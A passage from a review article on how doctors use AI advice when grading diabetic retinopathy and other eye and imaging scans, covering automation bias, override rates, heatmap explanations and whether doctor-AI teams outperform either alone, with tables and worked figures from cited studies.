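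Guo and colleagues report that 70.4% of changed answers went from wrong to right and 6.3% from right to wrong. Of the kept answers, 70.5% were right and matched the model's grade, 19.5% were wrong when the model's grade was right, and 3.5% were right when the model's grade was wrong. Combining these percentages with the overall accuracy gives approximate counts for all 5,082 readings.

| First answer | What happened | Final answer | Readings, approximate |
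|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Model agreed, doctor kept the answer | Right | 2,760 |
| Right | Model was wrong, doctor kept the answer | Right | 140 |
| Right | Doctor changed the answer | Wrong | 70 |
| Wrong | Doctor changed the answer | Right | 830 |
| Wrong | Doctor changed the answer | Still wrong | 270 |
| Wrong | Model offered a correction, doctor kept the answer | Wrong | 760 |
| Wrong | Model supported the mistake, doctor kept the answer | Wrong | 250 |

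On these numbers, under-reliance was about 48% (760 of 1,590) and over-reliance about a third (70 of 210). Both figures are rough, partly because a doctor could have found the right diagnosis further down the model's list of five. Guo and colleagues warn about blind reliance, but they also take the 140 cases of resistance as evidence that doctors kept judging for themselves. The estimates suggest that doctors resisted wrong advice only about two times in three. Even so, doctors in this study lost far more correct answers by rejecting useful advice than by accepting bad advice, because the model was seldom wrong when the doctor was right.

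Doctors became more confident when the model's grade matched theirs and less confident when it did not. The drop in confidence is useful because it can prompt a second look. But in the roughly 250 readings where the model's grade matched a doctor's mistake, the match probably made the doctor more confident in the wrong grade.

The study excluded poor-quality photographs and eyes with more than one disease. It also provides little evidence about screening, where most patients have no referable disease and a doctor may read hundreds of normal photographs between serious cases.

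### Deliberately wrong advice and the effect of experience

Researchers can study over-reliance more directly by altering the software's advice. In *The importance of clinical experience in AI-assisted corneal diagnosis*, Maehara, Ueno and colleagues (2025) showed 23 ophthalmologists 60 photographs of inflammation in the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye. The doctors decided whether the cause was an infection or an immune reaction, which affects whether to prescribe steroid drops. The software, CorneAI, had classified all 60 images correctly, but the researchers altered its output so that 30% of the answers were wrong. The doctors judged every image first without the software, then with it.

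Overall accuracy barely changed, from 75.2% to 75.9%, because two large effects nearly cancelled out. Accuracy rose from 83.3% to 92.1% when the advice was right and fell from 56.3% to 38.2% when it was wrong. The starting accuracies differ because the researchers chose difficult cases for the wrong advice.

Doctors' accuracy rose by 8.8 points on the 70% of images where the advice was right and fell by 18.1 points on the rest, so the two effects almost exactly cancelled out. If doctors reacted the same way to software that was wrong 10% of the time, their accuracy would rise by about six points. If it was wrong about a third of the time, their accuracy would not change.

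The table shows accuracy on the images with wrong advice.

| Group | Without advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 7 corneal specialists | 60.3% | 53.2% |
| 7 other board-certified ophthalmologists | 58.7% | 30.2% |
| 9 residents | 53.1% | 32.7% |

A first opinion is necessary to measure the effect of the advice. The residents got 67% of these images wrong after seeing the wrong advice, but they had already got 47% wrong without it, so the advice accounts for about 20 percentage points.

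Maehara and colleagues conclude that the corneal specialists were not misled, but the evidence for that is limited. Specialists gave about 76 right answers out of 126 without advice and 67 with it, a drop that could be chance or a real but smaller effect. The evidence that the other two groups were more vulnerable is much clearer. Board-certified ophthalmologists did no better than residents, although they averaged 7.4 years in the specialty compared with 2.9. Knowledge of the particular disease may matter more than years in practice, but the study cannot separate the two because the corneal specialists also had the most experience, averaging 14.7 years.

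The study used advice that was wrong 30% of the time. In a preliminary test, two of the researchers tried advice that was wrong half the time, and the many obvious errors made them distrust the software altogether. Doctors are probably most likely to follow a wrong answer when the software is usually right.

Kashiwagi, Toyoura and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment closer to DR grading because it used retinal photographs (*Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists’ judgments in glaucoma*). Forty-five ophthalmologists graded the severity of glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, in 120 photographs. At least a week later they graded the same photographs again with simulated AI advice. The researchers had told them that the system was highly accurate, but 30% of the advice was wrong by one severity level. Trainees graded 66.5% of photographs correctly when the advice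 was right and 41.5% when it was wrong. The gap was smaller for experts, 62.3% compared with 52.7%.

The ophthalmologists as a whole were about as accurate on photographs with wrong advice (47.9%) as they had been without help on all photographs in the first session (48.4%). They took slightly longer when the advice was wrong (9.3 seconds compared with 8.5), which suggests that some of them noticed a conflict.

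Experience gave less protection against wrong suggestions in a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists saw ten correct suggestions, which established the system's credibility, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. But very experienced readers ignored false alarms in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine people reading brain scans. They rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable with or without the software's false flags, while inexperienced readers rated 19 as unremarkable without the flags and 7 with them.

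Experience helps doctors reject wrong advice, but how much it helps varies widely between tasks. A doctor who can see why the advice is wrong has a reason to reject it, but one who finds the image ambiguous has little basis for overruling the software. Many people who grade DR photographs are general practitioners, nurses or technicians, so the results for less experienced readers are probably more relevant.

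Barakat and Lotter ran such an experiment for DR with language models in place of doctors. They gave the models a wrong referral recommendation and said it came from a system with 90% sensitivity and specificity. GPT-4o's AUC fell to chance, while MedGemma's was 0.76 on one dataset and 0.87 on the other. The two models reacted so differently that neither is a reliable guide to how doctors would behave.

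### Anchoring and the time needed to resist it

Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark has since 2018 used software to help ophthalmologists grade photographs for diabetic retinopathy. Bach and colleagues interviewed seven of its ophthalmologists and watched three of them at work for about four hours each. Patients wait at the hospital for their results, and the doctor must finish each screening within an hour of receiving the images. The software outlines microaneurysms and hemorrhages and colors the edges of each photograph green, yellow or red according to how many it finds.

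The doctors spent roughly 15 seconds on each photograph, but only about 5 seconds if the software had marked every photograph green. With ten photographs per patient, all-green labels cut the reading time from about two and a half minutes to less than one. Even a doctor who otherwise dismissed the colors went faster when they were all green. Bach and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to start from the first piece of information and adjust too little afterward.

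Reading green photographs faster can be reasonable, since many patients have healthy retinas and the hospital introduced the software partly to save time. But green means only that the software found no microaneurysms or hemorrhages. It does not detect exudates, cotton wool spots, new vessels or macular swelling, and one doctor recalled a green photograph that showed a large tumor. A doctor who hurries through green photographs has less time to notice what the software was not designed to find. Some of the doctors were also unsure what the colors meant.

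The researchers then built a prototype with three safeguards, and six ophthalmologists tried it:

- It hid the colors until the doctor had entered a diagnosis.
- If the doctor found an abnormality, it asked for a written reason before showing the software's result.
- If the doctor found nothing but the software did, it showed the software's finding and let the doctor reconsider.

Four of the six doctors thought the last safeguard would be the most useful for catching missed lesions. The written reasons were unpopular because the doctors already describe their findings in the patient's record. Two doctors who relied on the colors objected to hiding them, since they would have to examine every photograph as if it were new. One of the two said that with unlimited time "this would be the optimal way to do it". Three of the six doubted any of the safeguards would improve their accuracy, because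 they thought it was already as good as it could be.

The concern about time seems reasonable, even though the radiologists in Fogliato's experiment took no longer when they recorded their own diagnosis first. In Aalborg, the software saves time by letting doctors look only briefly at photographs that are probably normal, and hiding the colors would remove that saving. Bach and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so it is unknown whether the five-second readings missed any disease.

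### Overrides in a Spanish screening programme

There are few records of how often doctors overrule software in routine DR screening, but the University Hospital of Navarre in Spain has published some. Four trained general practitioners (GPs) there grade the photographs and refer suspicious or unreadable ones to an ophthalmologist, who decides whether the patient needs an examination in person. Since July 2020, the GPs have seen a proposal from the hospital's own software, NaIA-RD, before looking at the photographs. If they accept it, the system writes the report, so accepting is easier than overruling.

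*Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán et al., 2025) analyzed 22,962 screenings from the launch to the end of 2023. The GPs followed 98% of the proposals not to refer but only 49% of the proposals to refer, which implies that they rejected roughly 3,100 referral proposals. The GPs differed greatly from one another.

| GP | Screenings | Referral proposals followed | Patients referred | Patients given an eye examination |
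|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,543 | 23% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 6,902 | 61% | 16.7% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 5,089 | 87% | 29.2% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 428 | 29% | 11.7% | 6.1% |

An ophthalmologist who did not know the earlier decisions graded 328 of the rejected cases from 2020 and 2021 and judged 306 (93%) to be referable. The main error in this programme was therefore under-reliance on the algorithm, the opposite of automation bias. The 93% may not hold for all the rejected proposals, because the researchers sampled only cases that the GP had graded as mild DR. Proposals that the GP rejected after seeing no disease may have been wrong more often.

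The GPs screened patients from the same population, so the differences between them probably reflect how strictly they judged. If GP 1's patients had needed eye examinations as often as GP 3's, about 1,000 more would have had one. This is an upper estimate because some of GP 3's patients may not have needed an examination, and the quality of the photographs changed during the period.

Rejecting a correct proposal is not always poor care. Fewer than half of the patients GP 3 referred were then examined, because the ophthalmologist could often decide from the photographs and the patient's history that no examination was needed. A GP who knows this may choose not to refer borderline cases, much as some Thai nurses tried to spare patients a long journey.

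The GPs also referred 180 patients whom the software would have cleared. The ophthalmologists who reviewed the photographs found no apparent retinopathy in 150 of these patients and graded only one as severe. A later review found no signs of DR in that patient's images and attributed the severe grade to a data error.

The GPs saw the software's proposal before grading, so the records do not contain their unaided opinions. To partly make up for this, Pinto and colleagues ran the software on photographs from before the launch and compared its proposals with the GPs' unaided decisions. Agreement (kappa) rose from 0.20 in 2019 to 0.48 in 2023. GP 1 also came to agree with the software more, but still much less than GPs 2 and 3 did. This suggests that the software influenced the GPs, although changes in the photographs or in who was grading could explain part of the rise.

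### Learning or complacency

Greater agreement was probably an improvement for the Navarre GPs, because most of the proposals they had been rejecting were correct, at least in the sampled cases. But more agreement can also be a warning sign. The largest set of records on this question comes from *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), which studies software that checks CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The data cover 117,063 scans at a large academic health system, 62,915 of them taken after the software was introduced.

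Radiologists agreed with the software in 97% of the cases it cleared and 84% of those it flagged. They rejected about 30% of its flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate stayed roughly stable. The rate at which they diagnosed a clot that the software had not flagged stayed at 2% to 3%.

The fall could mean that radiologists learned which flags to trust, or that they stopped checking the flags carefully. Both could produce the same figures. Suppose the software flags 100 scans, and 88 of them really show a clot.

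| | False flags rejected, of 12 | True flags rejected, of 88 | All flags rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Second year, after learning | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Second year, after complacency | 4 | 8 | 12 |

A radiologist who has learned accepts nearly all the true flags and still rejects the false ones. A complacent radiologist also accepts more true flags, but accepts eight false ones too, and those patients may receive blood thinners they do not need. The hospital's records include only the last column.

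Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that fear of liability for a missed clot encourages radiologists to agree with the software's flags. Staff changes may also have contributed, since 309 radiologists signed reports before the software arrived and 187 afterward.

Repeat scans give a little evidence about whether radiologists were right to reject the software's flags. When a patient had another scan within 30 days of a rejected flag, the radiologist and the software both found no clot on the second scan in 65% of cases, and both found one in 31%. This suggests that many of the rejections were correct. But few patients had a second scan, and a clot can form or dissolve between scans.

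Years of experience had no clear effect on how often the radiologists accepted flags. This is consistent with the experiments, which measured how often doctors accepted advice known to be wrong, because an experienced radiologist could accept as many flags as a new one but choose better which to reject. Radiologists also continued to differ from one another, and some still rejected half of the flags after five years.

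Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose a trial that could distinguish these explanations. Some doctors would always have the software and some would never have it. Others would start using it at different times, and another group would begin with it and lose it at different times. The researchers would then compare patients' outcomes under doctors with different histories of use:

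- The immediate effect compares doctors using the software for the first time with doctors who have never had it.
- The habituation effect compares long-term users with doctors using it for the first time.
- The skilling effect compares doctors who have just lost the software with those who never had it.

The total effect of the software at any time is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Suppose doctors make the right decision for 75 of 100 patients without the software, 85 when they first use it and 80 after a year. The immediate effect is +10, the habituation effect is −5 and the total effect is +5. Measuring only the total effect would show a benefit but not the decline. A positive habituation effect would suggest that doctors are learning, while a negative one could mean complacency or alert fatigue, in which doctors start ignoring flags because there are too many. The rate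 at which doctors reject flags would help distinguish complacency from alert fatigue. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance took any account of such changes.

A clinic that cannot run a trial could extend the check used in Navarre by having a specialist who does not know the earlier decisions regularly grade a sample of accepted proposals as well as rejected ones. The clinic would then see whether its doctors were letting more of the software's mistakes through.

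## Whether assisted doctors beat the doctor or the algorithm alone

Doctors can grade more accurately with an algorithm's help and still be less accurate than the algorithm alone. To find out which is most accurate, researchers have to test the doctor alone, the algorithm alone and the doctor with the algorithm's output, ideally on the same photographs.

### Two claims and what the stronger one requires

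Let $P_D$ be the accuracy of the doctor alone, $P_A$ that of the algorithm alone and $P_T$ that of the team, meaning the doctor who sees the algorithm's output and makes the final decision. Augmentation means that the help makes the doctor more accurate:

$$P_T > P_D$$

Complementarity means that the team is more accurate than the better of the two:

$$P_T > \max(P_D, P_A)$$

If a doctor grades 75% of photographs correctly, an algorithm 85%, and the doctor with the algorithm 80%, the algorithm has improved the doctor's accuracy (augmentation), but the assisted doctor is still less accurate than the algorithm alone, so there is no complementarity.

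The team's lead over the algorithm depends only on the photographs where one of them is right and the other wrong:

$$P_T - P_A = \Pr(\text{team right, algorithm wrong}) - \Pr(\text{team wrong, algorithm right})$$

So the doctor improves on the algorithm only by fixing more of its errors than the doctor introduces. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out what this requires for yes-or-no decisions. If the doctor never abandons an answer that the algorithm shares, complementarity holds exactly when two conditions do:

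- **Human correction:** when the doctor overrules the algorithm, the doctor is right more often than wrong.
- **Algorithmic correction:** when the doctor switches to the algorithm's answer, the algorithm is right more often than wrong.

The hypothetical doctor in the previous section, who disagreed with the software on 100 patients, meets only one of these conditions. Most of the doctor's switches were right, but only 21 of the 49 refusals to switch were. The ophthalmologists in the ReVision study seem to have had the same problem, since most of the answers they kept against the model's advice were wrong.

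A doctor can correct the algorithm only if the two make mistakes on different photographs. The doctor must also be able to tell which of them to trust when they disagree, and this gets harder as the algorithm improves. If the algorithm is right in 70 of 100 disagreements and the doctor corrects 21 of its 30 errors, the doctor can reject up to 20 correct grades and still be more accurate than the algorithm alone. If the algorithm is right in 90 and the doctor corrects seven of its ten errors, the limit is six.

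### Google's experiment with grades and heatmaps

The best-known test of assisted DR grading is a 2019 Google study by Sayres, Taly and colleagues. *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* tested Google's later five-grade system. Ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 photographs from EyePACS, about 70% of which showed no DR, according to Modern Retina's *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms* (2019). Five of the graders were general ophthalmologists, four were retina specialists and one had just finished a retina fellowship. Three retina specialists set the reference standard by adjudication.

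Each doctor saw a given photograph in only one of three conditions, so no one could remember it from an earlier reading:

- Unassisted, the doctor saw only the photograph.
- With grades, the doctor also saw the algorithm's score for each severity level.
- With grades and heatmap, the doctor also saw which parts of the photograph had most influenced the scores.

| | Exact grade correct, eyes with DR | Sensitivity, moderate or worse DR | Specificity, moderate or worse DR |
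|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors unassisted | 47.5% | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Doctors with grades | 56.9% | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Doctors with grades and heatmap | 61.5% | 88.7% | 95.5% |
| Algorithm alone | 57.5% | | |

The figures for exact grades come from an early count of nine readers and 1,804 photographs, and the others come from the final ten readers. Doctors clearly do better with the algorithm's grades than without them. In a screening population of 1,000 people, 100 of them with moderate or worse DR, the grades would help doctors catch about eight more of the 100 while causing four or five more false alarms, which is a good trade. Adding the heatmap would catch one more patient and cause five more false alarms, a much worse trade.

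The evidence that assisted doctors outperform both unassisted doctors and the algorithm is weaker. On diseased eyes, doctors who saw only the algorithm's grades were about as accurate as the algorithm. Doctors who also saw heatmaps were four percentage points more accurate than the algorithm, but the margin of error on the doctors' figure is 5.5 points. Measuring accuracy only on diseased eyes also favors anything that makes doctors report more disease, because it ignores false positives.

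The results by type of doctor fit the conditions for complementarity better. General ophthalmologists were less accurate than the algorithm on their own and matched it when they had its help. Retina specialists matched the algorithm on their own and exceeded it with its help, plausibly because they are better able to recognize its mistakes. There were only four specialists, though, and the early abstract had credited the same effect to "retina fellows and trainees". Ehsan Rahimy, the co-author who described the results to Modern Retina, is a consultant to Google.

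Seeing the algorithm's score for every grade, rather than a single grade, can help doctors reach the right answer even when the algorithm's top grade is wrong. Sayres and Krause describe a photograph of moderate DR for which the algorithm gave no DR the highest score. Two of the three ophthalmologists who graded it without help also called the eye healthy, but all three who saw the scores graded it correctly, presumably because the second-highest score made them look again. Campagner and colleagues' two conditions leave out such cases, because Campagner and colleagues assume that a doctor keeps an answer that matches the algorithm's. One photograph shows little about how often this happens, but it is a reason to show doctors all the scores.

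Doctors were more confident with help and took longer, whether or not the eye had DR. They did not know they were being timed. Reading times fell during the experiment in all three conditions, most sharply with heatmaps, according to Ophthalmology 360. Some of the extra time may therefore have gone into learning to read an unfamiliar display.

### How integrated gradients produce a heatmap

Google's heatmaps came from integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It divides the credit for a network's score among the pixels of the image. The calculation starts from a baseline image, which can be entirely black, on which the network's score is close to zero. The software then changes the baseline into the photograph in small, even steps. At each step it calculates the gradient for every pixel, meaning how much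 the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. A pixel's credit is its average gradient along the way, multiplied by its total change. For pixel $i$ of photograph $x$ with baseline $x'$ and score $F$,

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The variable α runs from 0, the baseline, to 1, the photograph.

The steps matter because a network's score can level off. Suppose the score rises steadily from 0 to 0.9 as one pixel goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 0.9 as the pixel goes to 1. The gradient is zero at the finished photograph, so a map of simple gradients would give the pixel no credit. Along the path, the gradient is 1.8 for the first half and 0 for the second, an average of 0.9. Multiplying this average by the pixel's total change of 1 gives a credit of 0.9, which is the whole score.

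*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) sets out the rule that makes this more than a coincidence. For a smooth function, the credits of all the pixels add up to the difference between the score for the photograph and the score for the baseline:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

A heatmap of this kind explains the score even if the score is wrong. The heatmap also depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the photograph gets no credit, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, and very dark pixels tend to get little. This is a drawback for retinal photographs, because hemorrhages are darker than their surroundings.

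### Why heatmaps helped on diseased eyes and hurt on healthy ones

Heatmaps made the readers in Google's study more accurate on eyes with DR and less accurate on eyes without it, Ophthalmology 360 reported. They mainly helped with eyes that had some DR but left the algorithm uncertain, poor-quality photographs, and proliferative disease with signs that doctors often miss, such as scars from earlier laser treatment. In all of these cases, a doctor may overlook something visible, and the heatmap shows where to look.

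A heatmap highlights some pixels even in a healthy eye, because the credits assigned to the pixels must add up to the score, and even a low score for disease comes from some pixels more than others. If the software scales the colors to the strongest pixel in each image, a speck of dust can look as prominent as a hemorrhage. A doctor who sees the highlighted patch may then decide that a doubtful red dot is a microaneurysm. This explanation is an inference from how the method works, but it fits the small fall in specificity when Google added heatmaps. *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* reports that the readers could turn the assistance on and off, but this evidently did not prevent the loss.

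Small losses on healthy eyes matter in screening because most eyes are healthy. In Google's set of photographs, heatmaps added 4.6 points to exact-grade accuracy on the 30% with DR. A loss of two points on the other 70% would cancel that gain. The remedy may be to show a heatmap only when the algorithm detects possible disease or has low confidence in its grade.

### A network that displays its own evidence

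Integrated gradients explain a network after it has produced its score. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, built a network called a sparse BagNet, whose score comes directly from a map that a doctor can see. It treats a photograph of 512 by 512 pixels as a grid of about 3,600 overlapping patches, each 33 pixels wide, and separately assigns each patch an evidence value for DR. The average of these values determines the final probability, so the map contains everything that affects the result.

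A map with weak evidence everywhere would be little use to a doctor. Djoumessi and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$L = \text{cross-entropy} + \lambda \sum_{i,j,c} |A^c_{ij}|$$

Here $A^c_{ij}$ is the evidence for class $c$ (DR or no DR) at position $(i, j)$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. During training, the network can reduce the penalty by giving most patches values near zero, so only patches that help classify the image keep large values.

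Three ophthalmologists marked the lesions on 65 photographs, and 96% of the regions that the BagNet highlighted contained a marked lesion. The rate was 97% in moderate DR and 78% in mild DR, where there are fewer lesions. In a direct comparison, the BagNet reached 94.1%, while an after-the-fact method applied to a standard network reached 65.6%. On photographs from other collections, the BagNet's rate ranged from 66% to 97%. Djoumessi and colleagues did not measure what share of all lesions the BagNet highlighted.

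Djoumessi and colleagues describe the patch-based network's accuracy as comparable to the standard network's, and on the main test set it was 90.6% against 91.4%. But its AUC was lower (0.904 against 0.935, with non-overlapping confidence intervals), as was its sensitivity for any DR (70.9% against 76.5%). The network also cannot easily judge anything larger than a patch, such as new vessels spreading across the retina or the number of quadrants with hemorrhages, which the 4-2-1 rule requires. Djoumessi and colleagues acknowledge that it may explain advanced disease poorly. A doctor can see which patches counted, but the calculation within each patch is as opaque as in any other network.

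### What the marked regions did for six ophthalmologists

Six ophthalmologists with a median of nine years' experience then judged whether photographs showed any DR, including mild disease, which is a harder and less urgent question than whether to refer. They did one task without help, one with the network's prediction and confidence, and one with the prediction, confidence and up to 12 boxes around the most suspicious regions. Each task had 60 photographs, 20 each of no DR, mild DR and moderate DR. Djoumessi and colleagues fixed the network's accuracy at 75% by choosing photographs so that it classified 15 correctly and five incorrectly in each group.

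| Photographs | Network alone | Doctors alone | With prediction | With prediction and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DR | 75% | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Mild DR | 75% | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Moderate DR | 75% | about 78% | about 82% | about 81% |
| All | 75% | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |

The figures for moderate DR follow from the other rows. The prediction mostly helped doctors recognize healthy eyes. The boxes seemed to help further with mild DR, where accuracy rose by another 11.6 points, but accuracy on healthy eyes fell by 2.5 points. Neither change is large enough to rule out chance, but both went in the same direction as in Google's experiment. Marking lesions seems to make doctors more likely to report disease.

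The boxes also saved time. Doctors working alone took 15.2 seconds per photograph, compared with 15.9 with the prediction and 11.7 with the boxes. Heatmaps, by contrast, had slowed Google's readers. A dozen boxes may be quicker to check than a diffuse map, though the two groups also had different tasks.

### Whether those doctors beat the network

The evidence does not establish that doctors and the network do better together than either does alone, although doctors with the boxes were right 78.6% of the time and the network alone 75%.

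The 95% confidence interval for doctors' accuracy is 71.1% to 80.0% with the prediction and 74.1% to 82.5% with the boxes. Both include the network's accuracy of 75%. Each condition had 360 readings, and the network's answers would have been right in 270 of them. The doctors were right in about 273 with the prediction and 283 with the boxes, so with the boxes they fixed only about 13 more errors than they introduced. Three of the six doctors co-wrote the paper.

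The choice of photographs made the network easier to beat, because it was wrong about a quarter of them, compared with 9.4% of its ordinary test set. If doctors corrected half of the network's errors, they could reject one in six of its right answers on the selected photographs and still match its accuracy, but only about one in 19 on the ordinary test set. A doctor who beat the network in the study could therefore easily do worse than it in a clinic.

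Doctors can correct the network only on photographs it got wrong, and Djoumessi and colleagues had only 15 of these, or 90 readings per condition. They detected no effect of assistance on these photographs, good or bad, and concluded that the network's errors did not harm the doctors' decisions. That conclusion is too strong, because a difference of up to about 15 percentage points could be due to chance in a sample this small. The true uncertainty is larger because the six doctors saw the same 15 photographs. In the corneal and glaucoma experiments with deliberately wrong advice, accuracy fell by amounts that a study of this size might miss.

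The network may have been right in some of the cases counted as its errors. Two clinicians reviewed 30 photographs that the network had confidently classified as DR but whose reference grade was healthy. They typically found signs such as microaneurysms or exudates, which Djoumessi and colleagues considered too few or too slight for a diagnosis. Under the international scale, though, a single microaneurysm is enough for mild DR. If the reference grade was wrong, a doctor who correctly agreed with the network was counted as misled.

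The study is still good evidence that assistance helps doctors. Experienced ophthalmologists improved from 61.1% to 75.8%, far outside the margin of error.

### Doctors with less training in retinal disease

When unaided doctors are much weaker than the software, they should gain more from its help, but assisted doctors are less likely to beat the software alone. At Taichung Veterans General Hospital in Taiwan, five endocrinologists grade the photographs of about 700 patients a month. Li, Sheu and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinical Influence after Implementation of Convolutional Neural Network-Based Software*, compared their work in June 2019 with their work in October, after the hospital introduced VeriSee, a program made by Acer. With VeriSee, the endocrinologists could read a preliminary report before confirming or changing the grade.

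In June, the software and the unaided endocrinologists each caught 91% of the patients whom ophthalmologists judged to have referable DR, but specificity was 84% for the software and 50% for the endocrinologists. The endocrinologists marked 258 of 468 patients (55.1%) as referable, while the ophthalmologists judged 57 to be. Li and colleagues suspect that endocrinologists referred patients whenever they were unsure.

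In October, with the software's report available, the endocrinologists marked 216 of 503 patients (42.9%) as referable. They finished 77.6% of cases within the three-day limit, up from 66.8%. Li and colleagues had no ophthalmologists' grades for October, so the accuracy of the assisted doctors is unknown. Some of the fall in referrals could be due to missed disease.

Even so, the assisted doctors very probably did not beat both the software and unassisted doctors. If referable disease was as common in October as in June, about 61 of the 503 patients had it. In that case, at least 155 of the 216 patients marked as referable were false alarms, and specificity was at most 65%, which would be better than 50% but well short of the software's 84%. The doctors appear to have moved part of the way toward the software.

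Some doctors moved closer to the software's grades than others. Agreement with the software (kappa) rose from 0.37 to 0.65 for the endocrinologist who had been the most accurate without help, and from 0.05 to 0.17 for the least accurate. With only five doctors this difference may be chance, but the people who would gain most from advice do not necessarily take it.

*AI-Augmented Fundus Disease Screening by Non-Ophthalmologist Physicians*, a Korean study, compared physicians' accuracy with and without software. Two endocrinologists, a rheumatologist and a surgeon each read 500 photographs showing normal eyes or one of five retinal or optic nerve conditions, including DR. At least six weeks later they read them again with software that suggested diagnoses and colored the suspected lesions. Average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 64.7%, and every reader gained about 21 points. The preprint had reported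 a rise from 82.8% to 91.1% for the same readers, so the size of the gain depends on how the researchers scored the answers. All the assisted readings also came second, when the readers had more practice, which may have contributed to the gain.

A gain in accuracy also has to be worth its cost. *Enhancing diabetic retinopathy diagnosis and grading* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined a retrospective study of assisted DR decisions with a cost analysis.

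### A glaucoma study in which the team fell far short

In eye care, the clearest example of assisted clinicians doing worse than the algorithm alone comes from glaucoma. In *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*, Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 87 optometrists how urgently patients needed a glaucoma specialist: within three months, within three to twelve months, or not at present. The optometrists were right in 51% of cases alone and 60% with help from an algorithm that was right in 80%, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

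In an earlier version of the paper, *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (Gomez, Wang and colleagues, 2024), each optometrist judged 20 patients from test results and clinical data. They judged the first five without help. For the other three sets of five, they saw, in random order, the algorithm's recommendation alone, the recommendation with the three measurements that influenced it most, and the recommendation with a scorecard that added up points for each risk factor. The algorithm was wrong about one patient in each set of five.

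The table includes the share of the algorithm's right recommendations that the optometrists accepted, which follows from the published averages.

| What the optometrist saw | Accuracy | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 51% | | |
| Recommendation only | 58% | about 71% | 77% |
| Recommendation and three measurements | 60% | about 75% | 92% |
| Recommendation and scorecard | 62% | about 78% | 85% |

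The optometrists accepted wrong advice slightly more often than right advice, so they were not distinguishing between the two. This is probably because they and the models erred on the same patients. The wrong recommendations were for patients whose results had misled two different models, and those results were probably just as misleading to a person. The study has no record of what the optometrists thought about these patients before seeing the advice, so many may have reached the wrong answer on their own.

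Explanations did not help the optometrists tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Accuracy was similar in all three assisted conditions, although the optometrists preferred the scorecard and rated it more helpful than the recommendation alone. Agreement with the wrong recommendation was highest when they saw the three most important measurements, but Gomez and colleagues caution that there was only one wrong recommendation per condition. Still, a list of measurements that supports the algorithm's answer gives a doctor little help in finding reasons against it.

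The 29-point gap between the algorithm and the unaided optometrists probably overstates the algorithm's advantage in a clinic. The study judged referrals by when the patient actually had surgery, which is what the algorithm was trained to predict. An optometrist who sends a doubtful patient to a specialist early may be acting sensibly, but the study counted this as an error, and it was the optometrists' most common one. The study also selected cases so that the algorithm was 80% accurate. On a separate test set, the two models scored 77% and 71%.

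### The pattern in other tasks

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They expressed differences as Hedges' g, which is in units of the standard deviation, so that studies with different measures could be combined. On average, the teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

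The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI system were more accurate alone. The team beat both when people were more accurate (g = 0.46), but did worse than the system alone when the system was more accurate (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, the system was right 73% of the time in two tasks. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with help, while people looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with help, still less than the system. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. The retina specialists in Google's experiment and the Taiwanese endocrinologists fit this pattern.

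Most of the 106 experiments were not about medicine, and the search for studies ended in June 2023. The average is also slightly biased against teams. When a person and a system are about equally good, whichever scores higher in a small study has probably been a little lucky, and the team is compared with that score.

Campagner and colleagues reanalyzed seven clinical studies, none of which involved retinal photographs. In three of them, assisted doctors beat both the doctors alone and the algorithm alone, and in all three the doctors alone were at least as accurate as the algorithm. In one of these, a study of growths in the bowel, doctors overruled the algorithm rightly 954 times and wrongly 251 times, and assisted doctors scored about three points higher than doctors alone. In the other four studies, the algorithm was better than the doctors, who overruled it wrongly more often than rightly.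 Radiologists reading knee scans, for example, overruled it rightly 202 times and wrongly 238 times. Similarly, in Thailand's screening study for diabetic retinopathy, the specialists who reviewed the algorithm's results were less sensitive than the algorithm itself.

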